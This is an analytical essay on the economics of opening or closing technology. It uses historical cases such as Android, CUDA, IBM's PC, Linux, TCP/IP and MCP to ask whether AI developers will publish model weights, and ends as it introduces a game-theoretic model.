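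Google has since made Android less open without changing its licence. *Google takes next big leap in killing AOSP* (Holwerda, 2026) describes how Google moved more and more functions from the published code into closed components such as Google Play Services. Holwerda, who is openly hostile to Google, considers the published code alone unusable for 99% of smartphone owners. When Android 16 came out in June 2025, Holwerda (2025) reported in *Rumour* that Google was developing the system in private, publishing the code afterwards and leaving out the parts specific to its recent Pixel phones.

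In 2026 Google halved the number of full Android source releases. The December release was the first since June, and Google plans the next for the second quarter of 2027 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code*). The developers of GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, had to reverse engineer some Pixel driver changes.

Google needed openness most when manufacturers were still choosing an operating system. Most of them now depend on its apps, so publishing code attracts fewer new partners than it did in 2010. That explanation fits the timing of Google's move to private development, though its engineers may just find it easier to work that way.

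Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, similarly released the game's core rules under an open licence in 2000 to sell more rulebooks, then tried to impose a tighter licence in November 2022, after the game had become hugely popular. *Laws of Tech*, an essay that collects examples of Spolsky's strategy, describes how a coalition of other publishers forced the company to back down. They had built businesses on the old licence and were ready to defend it in court. Manufacturers of Android devices have less leverage, because Google owns the closed parts of the system.

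### CUDA is free but closed

Nvidia introduced CUDA, its programming platform, in 2006 and lets anyone download it for free. But CUDA is proprietary, and Nvidia built it only for its own chips.

Cournot's argument explains why CUDA is free. If Nvidia charged for it, it would sell fewer chips, and it earns far more from chips than it could from software licences. The argument holds even if Nvidia doesn't let others modify CUDA or run it on rival hardware. If CUDA worked equally well on every chip, Nvidia would share the extra demand with its competitors. By tying CUDA to its own chips, Nvidia keeps nearly all of the gain.

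So the theory predicts that complements will be cheap, but a company needs a further reason to make them open. IBM wanted other companies' programmers to work on Linux and did not want to depend on Microsoft's licensing terms. Google wanted manufacturers to build phones it would never have built itself. Published code also reassures customers that nobody can start charging them for the version they already have.

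AI companies can offer a chatbot for free and still keep its weights closed. Publishing the weights makes sense for a company that earns money when other people run the model on their own or rented machines. Nvidia keeps its CUDA software closed, but Gee reports that it has committed $26 billion to open-weight models, which can run on top of CUDA.

### Netscape and Sun

Netscape gave away its web browser in 1994 to sell the server software that delivers web pages. Browsers became free, partly because Microsoft gave its own away to businesses as well as individuals, which destroyed Netscape's income from business licences. But Netscape's server software did poorly, and the company's new owner, AOL, abandoned it. A free browser helps everyone who sells server software, including Microsoft, and Netscape's position in that market was too weak to make up for giving the browser away.

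Sun made its money from computers, but its Java system let the same program run on any manufacturer's machine. That made computers more interchangeable, when Sun needed the opposite. Spolsky called this a mistake in 2002, and Oracle bought Sun in 2010. Sun had other troubles, including competition from cheap servers running Linux, so the sale doesn't prove that Spolsky was right about Java. Sun is still stronger evidence for the theory than IBM or Android, because Spolsky made the criticism while Sun was still independent.

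### Can the theory explain too much?

Almost any product has several complements, so a determined writer can find a motive for almost any giveaway. AOL, for example, kept paying for the Netscape browser after it merged with Time Warner and dropped Netscape's servers. Spolsky explained that too, by arguing that entertainment companies benefit from cheap ways to deliver entertainment. He conceded that his account of Netscape was shaky, and that its managers had probably just gone along with whatever their programmers proposed.

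Later writers have been less careful. A 2024 blog post, *Commoditize Your Complements*, argues that Meta gave away its Llama models because free AI leads to more posts on Facebook and Instagram, and so to more advertising. But closed models can also generate posts, so this argument doesn't explain why Meta launched a closed model in July 2026. The post also presents Netscape as a triumph of the strategy, without mentioning that the server software Netscape hoped to sell became a commodity too.

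IBM's case has the same weakness. The column in Communications of the ACM finds some truth in three explanations for the company's support of Linux: it weakened Microsoft, it suited a business built on services, and it spread the cost of innovation. But according to a 2000 article in Salon, IBM had no clear open-source strategy until one day in December 1998, when its chief executive asked what the strategy was and his staff spent the day asking people in the industry. If a company can start a profitable giveaway without planning it, the theory may be better at predicting which giveaways last than who will start one.

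*Laws of Tech* defends Spolsky's idea as more specific than the claim that free products are good publicity, which it considers impossible to disprove. That is fair, but nearly all of the essay's many examples are companies that gave something away or made it cheap. A proper test would also count companies with a strong complement that kept their product closed, as Alphabet does with its best Gemini models.

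The theory becomes testable if a forecaster writes down four things before a release: which product the company expects to sell more of, its share of that market, what customers currently pay for the model, and what the free one costs to train. The theory implies, for example, that two companies should not both pay for equally good free models, because the second one gains nothing. Nvidia and Amazon both paid for open-weight models in 2026, so either they need different things from a model or cheap models are not the main thing they are paying for.

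## When has computing been sold as one package, and when in separate parts?

The argument from complements assumes that customers buy computers and software, or computing and AI models, from different sellers. For the first two decades of commercial computing, customers mostly bought from one manufacturer, which supplied the machine, the programs, the disc drives and the staff who kept it all running. The industry has since split into specialist layers and partly recombined, for reasons that also apply to AI.

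### IBM's fixed interfaces and free software

Engineers used to design each new computer from scratch, so programs written for an old machine would not run on a new one. Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000) quotes the business professors Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark calling the burden of supporting older systems "a problem of nightmarish proportions". IBM, which dominated the market for mainframes (large computers for companies and governments), responded in the mid-1960s with System/360. The machines in this family shared fixed interfaces, the rules by which a processor exchanges data with memory or a disc drive, so a customer could replace one part and keep the rest.

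IBM intended to sell all the parts of its computers itself. *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) describes how other firms began in the early 1970s to sell storage and memory that plugged directly into IBM's machines. These devices were always cheaper than IBM's and often faster. IBM could not patent the interfaces, because most were simple conventions. It sued some of the firms for stealing trade secrets and mostly won, but the damages were small and many of the firms survived.

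IBM's package also included software. According to the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product*, the company gave programs to its hardware customers as an incentive to buy machines, which undercut the independent companies trying to sell software. On 23 June 1969, IBM offered 17 programs separately for the first time.

The reasons IBM separated hardware from software are still in dispute. Wu (2023), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, credits antitrust law. IBM's general counsel warned that the company would lose if it had to defend selling the two together, and its chief executive decided to separate them in late 1968, hoping to avoid an antitrust case. The Justice Department sued anyway in January 1969 and sought to break up the company. Watts Humphrey, who ran programming at IBM, remembers the same fear in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part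 10*. He recalls the lawyers telling managers that a monopolist that ties one product to another breaks the law automatically.

In *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, Stapp (2020) argues that the split would probably have happened anyway, because computer companies bundle and unbundle all the time. Memoirs by IBM insiders support Wu's account of IBM's motive but cannot show what would have happened without the lawsuit. The effect was also slow. In 1987 American companies still sold only $5.9 billion of packaged software, compared with $14.2 billion of programming services.

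Selling software separately from hardware made software less open. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* points out that early mainframe makers shared source code liberally with customers because nobody yet thought of selling it. Once software had its own price, sellers had a reason to keep the code secret.

### Why separate parts improve faster

Baldwin and Clark argue that modular systems, which are built from parts with fixed interfaces, succeed because of the choices they give designers and customers. In Baldwin's example, a company redesigns four components of a computer. Each new design has an even chance of being worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one, and two succeed and two fail. If the components depend on each other so that customers must take all four or none, the redesign adds no value. If the interfaces are fixed, customers take the two good designs, keep the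 old versions of the other two, and gain $40.

Averaged over all sixteen possible outcomes, the all-or-nothing redesign is worth $15 and the modular one $40. If two rival firms attempt each component, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to three in four, and the average value of the modular redesign rises to $60. Customers therefore benefit when outsiders can make parts, even if the company that designed the system does not.

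If engineers fix the interfaces between parts before they understand how the parts affect each other, a dependency they missed can make the whole system fail. Some parts also work best undivided. Processors, for example, became larger and more tightly integrated while computers became modular. An AI model resembles a processor more than a computer in this respect, because a customer can switch from one model to another but cannot easily combine the coding ability of one with the French of another.

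### The IBM PC

IBM chose a modular design for its personal computer, launched in 1981. William Lowe, who first led the PC team, said that anything at IBM took four years and three hundred people. His team finished in about a year by buying parts from other companies, including a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. The only proprietary part was the BIOS, a small program that connects the hardware to the operating system. IBM expected copyright to protect it, but Compaq and others wrote their own versions, using engineers who had never seen IBM's code.

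Microsoft had kept the right to license its operating system to those other manufacturers. Wu suspects that IBM agreed to this because it feared antitrust trouble, since an exclusive licence would have taken no longer to arrange. Stapp cites Bill Gates, who said in 1994 that Microsoft had accepted a low fixed fee from IBM, with no royalty, because it expected to make its money from makers of compatible machines. Both accounts can be true, because Gates explains why Microsoft wanted the deal and Wu explains why a far larger company accepted it. IBM also declined to buy 10% of Microsoft in 1986, four years after the government dropped its case, either because it still feared antitrust trouble or because it underestimated Microsoft.

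IBM then lost control of its own product. When it tried to delay using Intel's new 80386 processor, competitors went ahead with it. By Baldwin's figures, IBM accounted for more than half of the computer industry's market value in 1985. Ten years later Microsoft was the most valuable company in the industry, followed by a smaller IBM and then Intel. Companies that specialised in particular layers held about three-quarters of the value.

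Any company could build PCs, but nearly all PC makers needed Microsoft's operating system and a processor based on Intel's design. The rest of the industry could become modular without Microsoft publishing its source code or Intel publishing its chip designs.

### Microsoft and the browser

Microsoft then used its control of the operating system to win another market. Netscape's web browser threatened Windows because programmers might write software that ran in the browser, and that software would work on any computer. Microsoft gave its own browser, Internet Explorer, away with Windows, and its contracts stopped PC makers from removing it. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in 1998, and in 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two.

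An appeals court overturned the break-up order in 2001 but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly through its restrictions on PC makers. It did not agree that tying a browser to an operating system was automatically illegal, the rule IBM's lawyers had feared in the 1960s. The judges thought combining software could benefit users, so they sent the question back to the lower court for a fuller assessment. The government dropped the tying claim and settled. Microsoft had to let PC makers promote rival browsers and had to disclose some of its interfaces, but it could keep Internet Explorer in Windows.

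By then most people used Internet Explorer. They could download another browser for free and faced few technical barriers to switching. Microsoft's advantage was that Internet Explorer was already installed on their computers, although it had also improved a great deal.

### Christensen's theory

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, tried to explain when each way of selling wins. At first a new product does less than its buyers need. A company that designs all the parts together can get the most out of them, so integrated products win. Over time, products improve faster than buyers' needs grow. Once a product is good enough, buyers won't pay much for further improvement and start to care more about price and convenience. Companies then agree on standard interfaces, specialists make the parts, and modular products win.

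In a 2006 interview reproduced in Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*, Christensen also said that the ability to make money moves to whoever controls the "performance-defining subsystem", the part that still limits how well the product works. Buyers still want that part to improve, so its maker can charge for improvements, while the makers of the other parts compete on price. *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, by Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, starts with the example of the PC. IBM bought the PC's processor and operating system from outsiders when it was making 95% of all mainframe profits, and Intel and Microsoft went on to take most of the computer industry's profits.

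Christensen's best-known example of low-cost rivals overtaking established companies is steel. Dubach (2026), in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, retells it as a warning to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the 1960s small steel mills began making reinforcing bars, the lowest-quality product in the industry. Nucor built its first mill for $6 million, when a conventional plant cost $500 million or more. The large steelmakers gave up reinforcing bars, which earned them little, and their average profitability improved. The small mills then moved into structural steel and later sheet metal, until the large companies had no higher-margin market left to retreat to.

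### How well does the theory predict?

Christensen made several bad predictions. In 2006 he expected the iPod to decline as music players became modular. In 2007 he expected the iPhone to fail, and in 2012 he worried that cheaper Android phones would do to Apple what PCs had done to its computers. Even in disc drives, the industry he had studied most closely, he expected 1.8-inch drives to displace companies that stayed with 2.5-inch ones, but manufacturers no longer make 1.8-inch drives.

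Stratechery argues that disruption theory describes business buyers, who compare features and prices on a list, while consumers also value how pleasant a product is to use, and no product can be too pleasant. Two Truths and Take's *Disruption Theory is Real, but Wrong* finds this explanation unsatisfying and argues that groups of products cause the disruption. The iPhone and Instagram were high-quality products aimed at demanding customers, but together they ruined the market for cheap digital cameras. Christensen later said he was wrong to compare the iPhone with other phones, because it competed with computers. This is a serious problem for forecasters, who have to know in advance which products to compare.

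The broadest test comes from MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, which reports a survey of experts on 77 cases from Christensen's books. The researchers did not mention disruption until the end of each interview, and they looked for four elements of the theory. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the results:

- established companies were steadily improving their products (53 cases);
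- those products came to exceed customers' needs (17 cases);
- the companies could have responded to the new competitor but failed to (47 cases);
- they floundered as a result (48 cases).

Only seven cases had all four. If the elements were unrelated, about four or five cases would have had all of them by chance.

The finding about customers' needs matters most for AI, because the switch from integrated to modular products depends on products exceeding those needs. The experts thought this rarely happened, even in computing, because customers found uses for the improvements. When office networks became faster, for example, people sent more data over them. The survey relied on one or more experts per case, and it tested the theory of disruption rather than the prediction about modular products. Even so, a forecaster should not assume that buyers will stop wanting better AI models.

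### Bundles and routers in AI

Closed developers now sell their models together with software that uses them. Anthropic's paid Claude subscriptions include Claude Code, an agent for writing software, and OpenAI's ChatGPT subscriptions include a similar agent, Codex. Google has built Gemini into its search engine and office programs. Gradient Flow's *Your AI bill is a tax on scale* notes that business customers also get hosting, security features, technical support and a company that is contractually responsible when something goes wrong.

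Christensen's theory gives a reason for this besides the wish to lock customers in. Agents still make mistakes on long tasks, and a developer that makes both the model and the agent can train the model on the agent's tools, while an outside company has to work with the model as it is. If the difference is large enough for customers to notice, the bundle should keep winning until agents are reliable.

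Other companies make it easier to buy the parts separately. Most providers and the programs that run open-weight models accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so changing models means changing two lines of code, according to Dubach. OpenRouter covers more than 400 models from more than 80 providers, according to Stripe, the payments company that agreed on 19 August 2026 to buy it. It can also pick a suitable model for each request. Orrick's *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026) describes how customers can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral without rewriting their code or renegotiating contracts.

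The companies did not disclose the price. SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) lists reports ranging from over $7 billion to over $8 billion. OpenRouter had raised money a few months earlier at a valuation of $1.3 billion, according to Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026). The jump suggests Stripe expects profit to move from models towards the service that chooses between them. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) calls that service a "strategic control point".

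Semafor suggests that routing may become a cheap commodity, and Christensen's theory supports this view. Customers reach a router through an interface that its rivals can copy, so the router is easy to replace, just as the router makes models easy to replace. Microsoft, by contrast, could charge for its operating system because PC makers had no good substitute. Stripe may still benefit if cheap routing brings customers to its payment and billing services, which would make OpenRouter another complement sold cheaply.

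Switching models is harder than Dubach suggests. A company has to test a new model on its own tasks and adjust its instructions, and it cannot take a customised version of a closed model with it. Gradient Flow adds that a company that moves to running open weights on its own machines takes over work the provider used to do, such as monitoring, security and planning for enough chips. Renting an open-weight model from a host avoids much of this work.

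### Are open models good enough?

Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk argued in September 2026 that open models had become good enough for buyers. In his view, the important advance came in November 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI became far more useful than their predecessors. Buyers then needed open models to reach that level, not to equal the best closed model. He thinks open models reached it in the summer of 2026, or as early as April by a looser definition.

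O'Grady's main evidence is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It was comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on one general index, and it cost about half as much as Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Claude Fable 5. He concedes that closed models still lead overall. On an index of practical agent tasks, Claude Opus 5 came first and Kimi K3 tenth. But he thinks the difference between the best models and those just below them is unimportant for many tasks.

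Lambert (2026) gave the opposing view in February in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, arguing that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Many people, including Lambert, still paid for the most capable model even as open ones improved. He works on open models at Ai2 and calls himself one of their biggest advocates, so his doubts are more credible than a closed developer's would be. But he accepts that costs fall enormously once a permissively licensed open model can do a particular task.

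The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "good enough" depends on what a task is worth. Suppose an open model costs $1 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while a closed one costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time. The closed model costs $2 more and succeeds one more time in ten, so it is the better choice only if success is worth more than $20. A company should therefore choose the open model to sort customer emails, but probably the closed one to fix a flaw in its payment system.

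They do disagree about the future. O'Grady's argument implies that a growing share of spending will go to tasks where the cheaper model is the better choice. Lambert's implies that new, more valuable tasks will appear quickly enough to keep most of the money with closed developers. Menlo Ventures' survey supports Lambert, since open models' share of American companies' spending fell even as their share of use rose. But on Vercel's gateway, open models' share of spending rose during the summer. Kimi K3 came out only in July, so neither source shows much about how buyers responded to it.

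O'Grady chose his threshold after seeing which models had changed the industry. Someone could have used the same method a year earlier to declare open models good enough, but buyers kept paying for better ones. His case would be stronger if customers who could afford the newest closed models stopped upgrading.

### What each outcome would mean for weights

Routers let an application switch between models. Open weights also let it choose which company runs a given model, because any host can run it. Computing customers have often been able to choose between products without being able to choose who supplies each one. A PC maker in the 1990s could buy each component from a different supplier, but only Microsoft could sell it Windows.

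| Outcome | Who earns the profit | What happens to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers keep needing better models and agents | Developers of the best bundles | The best models stay closed, and open ones take cheaper work |
| Models are good enough, and open ones are cheapest | Sellers of chips, computing, agents and applications | Companies in those layers publish models, while companies that sell only models struggle to keep doing so |
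| Models are good enough, and closed developers match open prices | Sellers of applications, and perhaps routers | Weights can stay closed although customers switch freely |

Customers might find the last two outcomes hard to tell apart, since both would let them choose among many cheap models through one interface. The difference would matter mainly to customers who need control over a particular model. A bank may want to test one version, approve it and run it unchanged for years. A company that has customised a model may want to move it to a cheaper host. Open weights allow both, while a router can offer only the models its suppliers still sell.

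Published weights would also limit prices in the last outcome. Once an open model is good enough for a task, any host can keep offering it, even if its developer publishes nothing more. A closed developer could charge extra for convenience or reliability, but could not raise the price of that task far above the cost of running the open model. Closed models might therefore stay cheap even if they won nearly all the business.

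## When do open standards win in computing?

Routers can swap one AI model for another because most providers accept requests in the same format. That format is a standard, a shared specification that lets products from different companies work together. A standard is open when any company may use it on equal terms. Whether a company gains from opening its technology depends on how much users benefit from using the same technology as others, and on how much of that benefit the company can keep.

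### Why users gather on one technology

A telephone is more useful when more people have one. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, called this a direct effect. They also described an indirect effect, in which programmers write more software for popular computers, so each buyer benefits when others buy the same kind. Economists call both network effects.

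In Katz and Shapiro's model, companies sell equally good products to buyers who must guess how many people will join each company's network. A buyer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is the product's basic value to that buyer and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network with *y* expected users. In equilibrium, these guesses are correct.

This example uses invented numbers but follows the model. Companies A and B have no production costs. Each can charge 10 plus the value of its network, minus the total number of units the two companies sell. A network adds 8 to the price when it has 6 users, 14 when it has 12, and 17 when it has 18.

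| What buyers expect | Users | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate networks of equal size | 6 each | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| Everyone on A's network | A 12, B none | 12 | 144 | 0 |
| Compatible products sharing one network | 9 each | 9 | 81 | 81 |

In the second row, A wins the whole market because buyers expect it to, although its product is no better than in the first. B can't sell anything even at a price of zero. Economists call this tipping. Making the products compatible would raise B's income from nothing to 81 and cut A's from 144 to 81. Katz and Shapiro found more generally that companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, and companies with small networks tend to favour it.

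A market that has settled on one technology is hard to move, even to a better one. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) points out that the first people to leave an established technology suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. Users may therefore all wait for each other to switch, which the paper calls excess inertia. But once some users leave, others may rush to follow for fear of being stranded.

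Varian (1998), in *Networks and Positive Feedback*, taught students that tipping is likely when unit costs fall steeply with scale and buyers want much the same thing. If buyers want variety instead, he said it depends. AI models seem to fit this second case, since training is a large fixed cost and customers want different things. However, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think tipping is rare and that low production costs and good management explain most lasting success, according to West (2003) in *How open is open enough?*.

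### The size of the market times the share of it

In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian repeats his and Carl Shapiro's equation for choosing between opening and controlling a technology. A company's reward equals the total value of its industry multiplied by the company's share of that value. Opening a technology usually raises the total but lowers the share.

In the table, if buyers expect A to dominate, A gets all of a total of 144 by keeping control and half of 162, or 81, by making its product compatible, so it should keep control. If buyers expect two equal networks, A gets half of 72, or 36, without compatibility, so compatibility more than doubles its income.

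A company gains from opening its technology when the industry grows by a larger factor than the company's share shrinks. In another invented example, a company whose share would fall from 60% to 20% needs the market to more than triple. If its share would fall only from 5% to 4%, the market needs to grow by more than a quarter. The equation is true by definition, so estimating the growth and the new share before deciding is the hard part.

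Varian's examples mostly fit the idea that dominant companies have less reason to support open standards than their smaller rivals. In the 1890s the Bell System refused to let competing telephone companies use its long-distance service. Small American carmakers wanted standard parts so that they could buy as cheaply as Ford and General Motors. The two larger companies showed no interest at first, but by the late 1920s both had seen the savings and joined in. Even a dominant company may therefore favour a standard if it cuts costs enough.

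### TCP/IP against OSI

In the 1970s each large computer manufacturer had its own way of connecting machines, and IBM's network could not easily exchange data with a rival's. Two groups designed common protocols, or rules for exchanging data. Researchers funded by the US Defense Department developed TCP/IP to link military and university networks, and the department moved its own network, the ARPANET, to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. Computer industry representatives planned the other project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), in the late 1970s as a comprehensive set of standards (Russell 2013, *The Internet That Wasn't*).

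OSI and TCP/IP were both open, but their backers wanted different things. IBM's competitors and several European governments supported OSI because an international standard would stop IBM from setting the rules, much as Katz and Shapiro would predict. The Defense Department needed a working network and had no networking product to sell, so it could give the technology away. It also paid the University of California, Berkeley, to build TCP/IP into its version of the Unix operating system. Many university computer science departments could then join the network with software they already had.

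OSI had more official support than TCP/IP. From August 1990, the American government required federal agencies to specify OSI when buying networking products, but dropped the requirement in 1995 because most buyers had chosen TCP/IP by then.

Engineers who took part disagree about why TCP/IP beat OSI. Chiappa (2013), replying to Russell on a mailing list about internet history, found the article pretty accurate but thought it dwelt too much on the standards process. TCP/IP had a head start in users, and people join a network to reach other people. Crocker (2013), who was on the internet engineers' steering group in 1992, disputed Russell's account of that year, when a senior board chose an OSI protocol to replace part of TCP/IP and the engineers revolted. Crocker thought the protocol had a reasonable chance against the other candidates until the board chose it prematurely. If so, TCP/IP's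 head start did not settle every technical question, although it made a wholesale move to OSI very unlikely.

### Unix and Linux

AT&T's researchers began writing Unix in 1969. A 1956 antitrust settlement barred AT&T from selling computer products, so for years Unix spread mainly through research universities and a few companies that bought licences to the source code. By the 1980s Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and DEC were all selling their own versions of Unix on workstations, which were powerful desktop computers for engineers.

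Each Unix vendor wanted its version to be similar enough to the others to attract software, but different enough to keep customers. In 1988 IBM, HP, DEC and others formed an alliance to counter a partnership between AT&T and Sun. Industry committees published common specifications, and it became cheaper for customers to switch manufacturers. According to West, none of the four workstation makers ever had more than 35% of the market. Microsoft, meanwhile, kept sole control of Windows.

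Linux came from outside these companies. The programmer Richard Stallman set out in 1984 to write a free operating system like Unix. By 1990 his project had most of the tools but no kernel, the core program that runs everything else. Linus Torvalds, then a student, began writing one for his PC in 1991 and asked for help over the internet. By early 1993 anyone could download a working version of Linux.

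According to West, Linux succeeded because users wanted a cheap Unix without AT&T's licence, some programmers rejected the idea of owning software, and the internet made it easy to work together. Linux also ran on ordinary PCs, which cost much less than workstations. It followed the published Unix interfaces, so Unix programmers had little to relearn. In Farrell and Saloner's terms, the first people to switch gave up very little.

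Large companies invested in Linux after it already worked. IBM, Compaq, Oracle and Novell invested in the Linux distributor Red Hat in March 1999, and HP, IBM, Intel and NEC paid for a joint laboratory. Many of these companies competed with each other, but they all wanted to depend less on Microsoft. Some, like IBM, also hoped to sell Linux machines and services.

Linux's licence may have made cooperation easier. A company that distributes a modified Linux must publish its changes on the same terms, so no contributor can turn the shared work into a private product. The Berkeley versions of Unix have no such rule, and Apple built the core of Mac OS X on one of them while keeping its graphical interface proprietary. But the Apache web server succeeded under a similarly permissive licence, so a rule like Linux's was not essential to success.

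### The Linux comparison for AI

People who expect open-weight models to follow Linux talk of a coming "Linux moment". *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's joint letter to American policymakers, argues that open-source software now supports most of the internet and that open weights could likewise let many companies build on shared technology. Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and more than 200 other organisations signed it. Google and OpenAI also signed, though they keep their best models closed, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company will release.

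Programmers have built a lot around open weights, including tools for fine-tuning, common file formats and software such as vLLM that serves a model to many users at once. They have published more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Open models benefit from an indirect network effect, because a popular model attracts more tools and better support on more chips. But the number of derivatives overstates the effort behind them, because many are probably the same model compressed to fit a smaller machine.

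Linux improves because its maintainers can add an outsider's correction to the next version, and every user then gets it. Fine-tuning an open model, by contrast, produces a separate model. A developer has no routine way to combine thousands of fine-tuned models into one that is better at everything, and usually trains the next generation from scratch. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) cites studies which found that published models stay mostly unchanged while their communities move on to newer ones. Developers do learn from outsiders' methods, data and bug reports, but this is much less help than Linus Torvalds received with Linux.

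Linux's sponsors also shared the work, and a programmer's contribution stayed useful for years, whereas an AI developer usually pays for each new generation of models alone. If a sponsor left Linux, others could continue from the same code. Qwen's users would still have the old models if Alibaba stopped publishing new ones, but they could not cheaply train the next one.

Switching models is also easier than switching operating systems. Moving a Windows program to Linux can mean rewriting much of it, while an application can change models with little more than a round of testing. Most fine-tuning and serving tools support many models, so a Qwen user gains little when other people choose Qwen over Kimi. This makes it hard for closed developers to lock in customers as Microsoft did, but it also makes the open side less likely to settle on one model, as it did with Linux.

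### Who controls the open tools?

The tools for running open-weight models resemble Linux more than the weights do, because outsiders can improve the tools a piece at a time. Lee and colleagues studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs these models on people's own computers. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA on ordinary processors, since the official code was written for an expensive Nvidia chip. Other popular programs, such as Ollama and LM Studio, now depend on it.

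One study sorted 7,681 accepted changes by author and by the part of the program they affected. Individuals wrote about 65% of the changes in the earliest quarters but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over. Hardware companies worked hard to support their own chips, but model developers did very little. Among 69 model families with at least five changes each, the typical developer had contributed none, and developers wrote only 6.7% of the changes overall. The core team and people with no known employer wrote nearly two-thirds. Outsiders therefore do help open-weight developers, but mostly by making their models run.

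Nvidia's engineers wrote about half of the 2026 changes to llama.cpp's support for Vulkan, an open interface for graphics chips from any manufacturer. They had contributed almost nothing before late 2024. One of them added a feature that works only on Nvidia chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for other chips could follow. Nvidia's rivals AMD and Moore Threads instead wrote thin layers of code that let their chips use llama.cpp's support for CUDA, Nvidia's own interface.

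In February 2026 Hugging Face hired Gerganov and the core llama.cpp team. The code still has the permissive MIT licence, so anyone can copy it and start a competing version. But Hugging Face also hosts most of the models, and its programmers wrote the script that converts them into GGUF, the file format llama.cpp uses, and the feature that downloads them from its site. Lee and colleagues conclude that control has moved from the models to the tools needed to run them. That fairly describes who sets the defaults, but the right to copy the code limits how far Hugging Face can abuse its position, though a rival would need enough programmers to support 17 kinds of hardware and more than a hundred model families.

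Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD have all invested in Hugging Face. They compete with each other but benefit from a distributor that none of them controls, much like the companies that paid for Linux. Hugging Face reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having a dominant investor.

### Standards for weights or for interfaces?

GGUF is useful only to people who have the weights. Other standards specify how software communicates with a model, and they work equally well when the weights are secret.

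The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that markets stay open when customers can easily replace one component with another, whatever the licence. Unix attracted collaborators even though AT&T's licence was proprietary, because programmers could add small tools that worked with the existing ones. OpenOffice had open code but was a single large program, and it never attracted much of a community. In the 1990s Netscape and Microsoft packed features into their web servers, while Apache kept a small core that anyone could extend and became by far the most popular. These cases are hand-picked, and Windows is a counterexample, since thousands of companies could write programs for it without loosening Microsoft's control.

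Anthropic took this approach with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which it published in November 2024. MCP gives AI applications a common way to find and use outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate pieces of software without MCP but only 110 with it, because each application and each tool needs to support the protocol just once.

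Anthropic opened MCP but kept Claude's weights closed. Katz and Shapiro's result suggests why it opened the protocol. ChatGPT had far more users than Claude in 2024, so few companies would have built connections that worked only with Claude. OpenAI adopted MCP in 2025, and Anthropic later handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Varian describes a similar move by Microsoft, which submitted its programming language C# to a standards body because programmers were wary of a language that one company controlled. Microsoft may have kept some control through patents, and O'Reilly says the foundation gives MCP only "a partial guarantee of its independence".

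OpenAI's request format became a standard without any such handover. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways to make products work together: negotiating, leaving the choice to the market, following a leader, and using converters. Other providers followed OpenAI by copying its format, and OpenRouter converts between the rest. OpenAI still has an advantage, because a leader can change its technology often enough to keep imitators behind.

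Interfaces do not give customers everything that open weights do. The developer Drew Breunig told O'Reilly that each new version of the leading closed models sets more of its behaviour in the weights, where customers can't edit it. He has started using the open-weight models GLM and Kimi because they follow instructions better inside his own software. If many developers come to agree, demand for open weights will grow even where closed models are easy to switch between. For now, such developers seem to be a minority. Addy Osmani, who runs a conference on AI coding with O'Reilly, said almost nobody he works with modifies weights, though they constantly rewrite the software around the model. Menlo's survey also found that few AI developers train models further. Nearly every AI application could therefore adopt open protocols in the next few years without any model developer having to publish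 the weights of its flagship model.

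## What do economic models predict about how open a developer will be?

Open protocols let customers switch between AI models without any developer publishing its weights, so a developer needs some other reason to publish. Several economists have modelled such reasons mathematically as games. They specify what each company can choose and what it earns from each choice, then work out what every company would do if it expected the others to follow their own interests. The predictions are only as reliable as the assumptions, but anyone can change an assumption and recalculate.

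*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) contains the most detailed game-theoretic model of AI.

### One customer and two developers

An established developer, the incumbent, sells access to its AI model. Its customer is an application company, such as the maker of a coding assistant, that builds a product on the model. In the first period, the incumbent sets a fee per unit of use and a level of openness. The customer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model, and users decide how much to use the product. In the second period, a rival developer offers an equally capable model at a low fee. Both developers set their terms, and the customer stays or switches.

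Openness, written *η* (eta), measures how much the developer's disclosures reduce the customer's work, on a scale from zero to a fixed maximum. Downloadable weights raise *η*, as do good documentation, published tools and stable interfaces, so a closed model can score above zero.

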